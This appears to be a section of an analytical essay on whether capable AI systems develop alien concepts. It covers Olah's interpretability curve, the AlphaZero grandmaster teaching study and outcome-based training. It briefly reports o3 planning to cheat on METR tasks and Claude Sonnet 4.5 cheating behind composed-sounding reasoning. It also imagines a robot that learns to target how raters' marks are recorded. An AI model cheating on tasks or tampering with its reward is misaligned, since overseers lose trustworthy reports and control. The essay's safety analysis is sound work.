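A robot that can foresee effects its owner can't may also use concepts that its owner lacks. The best-known conjecture about this comes from Chris Olah, who in 2019 led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Evan Hubinger (2019) presents it as a curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, but stresses that the account is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

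The curve shows how easily people can understand a model as it gets more capable. Very simple models are easy to understand because a person can read off what each number does. Somewhat better ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and contain muddled versions instead. Stronger models have room for the proper concepts, so they are clearer again. For example, Olah had noticed that the image classifier InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected models to keep getting clearer until they reached roughly human ability, after which their concepts would remain crisp but become increasingly alien.

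Olah had examples of the rise, but the fall was a guess about models that didn't exist yet. The reversal in how well vision models predict monkey neurons doesn't confirm that guess, because backgrounds and watermarks are hardly the crisp new concepts he had in mind. A system can also surpass people in some areas and not others. It may be far beyond them at chess and well behind them at noticing that a guest feels left out, so its concepts could become alien in one area and stay muddled in another.

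Hubinger thinks the fall in interpretability may depend on who is doing the interpreting. With help from AI systems, people might still understand concepts that they couldn't understand alone. This would work only if they could trust what those systems told them, which is again ARC's problem of getting an honest reporter.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for concepts beyond the human level, because machines have played it better than people for decades. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Earlier research found many human chess concepts inside its network. This is good evidence that some human concepts come from the structure of a task and not just from human data, although people invented the rules of chess.

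Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for concepts that human players lack. They compared the sequences of moves that AlphaZero preferred with the ones it had considered and rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's activity that distinguished the two. If $z_t^+$ is the activity after $t$ moves of the preferred sequence and $z_t^-$ is the activity at the same point in a rejected one, they wanted the simplest direction $v$ for which

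$$v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \quad\text{at every step } t.$$

They then kept only the candidates that were both teachable and novel, which were fewer than 2% of the total. A candidate was teachable if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could study positions that illustrated it and then choose better moves in new positions. It was novel if AlphaZero's patterns of activity on positions from its own games accounted for it better than those on positions from top human games.

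Four leading grandmasters tried positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in some of them, and then tried new positions. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most strong players would capture a pawn-side target with the rook and continue an attack on the king's side of the board, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side. Schut and colleagues found that many of the concepts combined familiar ideas in ways that went against the principles people learn.

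The experiment shows that a machine can learn concepts that are new to people but that people can still understand. It doesn't show how often this happens. The filter for teachability removed 97.6% of the candidates. Some of these were probably already known to the student or useful only in a single position, but others may have been too strange to teach. The method also finds only concepts that lie along a single direction. And the people taught were four of the best players in the world, whereas the people who oversee a household robot won't have comparable expertise in every subject it has mastered.

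Chess also makes the fifth premise look easier to satisfy than it is. However odd AlphaZero's ideas become, the rules still define checkmate, and anyone who knows them can see who has won. But a robot with a new theory of hospitality might change what it counts as a good dinner.

### When training rewards only results

AlphaZero learned only from the outcomes of games. Developers also train language models on outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, but these models start with concepts from human text. This training lets unused human concepts fade, and it doesn't by itself require the model to write out its reasoning in words that people can follow.

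At least some reasoning stays readable under such training. For example, o3's reasoning included explicit plans to cheat on METR's tasks. But people can only flag what they can read, so we can't tell from such examples how much of a model's reasoning has become obscure. Readable reasoning can also leave out what matters. In one case, added desperation led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to cheat, but its reasoning sounded composed.

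A model's behaviour can change a lot without its concepts changing. Training on insecure code, for instance, seems to have brought out a concept that the models already had. The divergence in the over-optimisation law measures only how much a model's answers have changed, so it doesn't show whether the model has formed new concepts or is using old ones differently.

To tell whether a model is losing human concepts through disuse or replacing them, researchers could repeat the odd-one-out tests throughout a long run of outcome-based training, using the model's internal activity as well as its answers. If similarity to people fell only for concepts that the task didn't use, the cause would be disuse. If it fell for the concepts in use, the model would be replacing them, which would be more worrying.

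### When keeping the old concepts would be enough

Optimists can reply that learning new concepts doesn't require losing old ones. Physicists who learn relativity can still use Newton's concept of force to design a bridge, and AlphaZero seems to have both familiar chess concepts and new ones. A superhuman robot might likewise keep an ordinary concept of harm alongside concepts that nobody else has.

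But its goal also has to stay attached to the old concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) points out that an agent's goals depend on its model of the world. Even a machine that wants only paperclips needs something in its model that stands for paperclips, and a big enough change to the model could make it unclear what the goal refers to, which the essay calls an *ontological crisis*. New concepts are also new candidates for the goal. A robot that has learned to care about the guests' welfare instead of the raters' approval may later discover how the raters' computer records their marks. If training continues, the concept of that recording process could predict reward better than the concepts of welfare or approval.

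The old concept must also apply sensibly to new options. Suppose the robot learns enough about the brain to make guests feel content by adding a physically harmless scent to the dining room. Its concept of harm, learned from burns and insults, may not settle whether this is acceptable, and the robot's owner may never have thought about it. The theorem about natural latents doesn't apply here, because it requires both observers to make the same predictions, and a superhuman system would make better predictions than we do.

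Keeping the old concepts would therefore be enough for a robot that uses its superior knowledge for limited purposes. For example, it could invent a new way to cook fish, then check the plan against its ordinary concept of harm and ask its owner about anything the concept didn't clearly cover. This would work only if the owner could understand the question, as the grandmasters understood AlphaZero's ideas, and the robot chose among a modest number of plans. If it instead searched millions of plans that only its new concepts made possible, and picked the one that seemed safest by its old concept of harm, it would probably pick one that was more harmful than it seemed.
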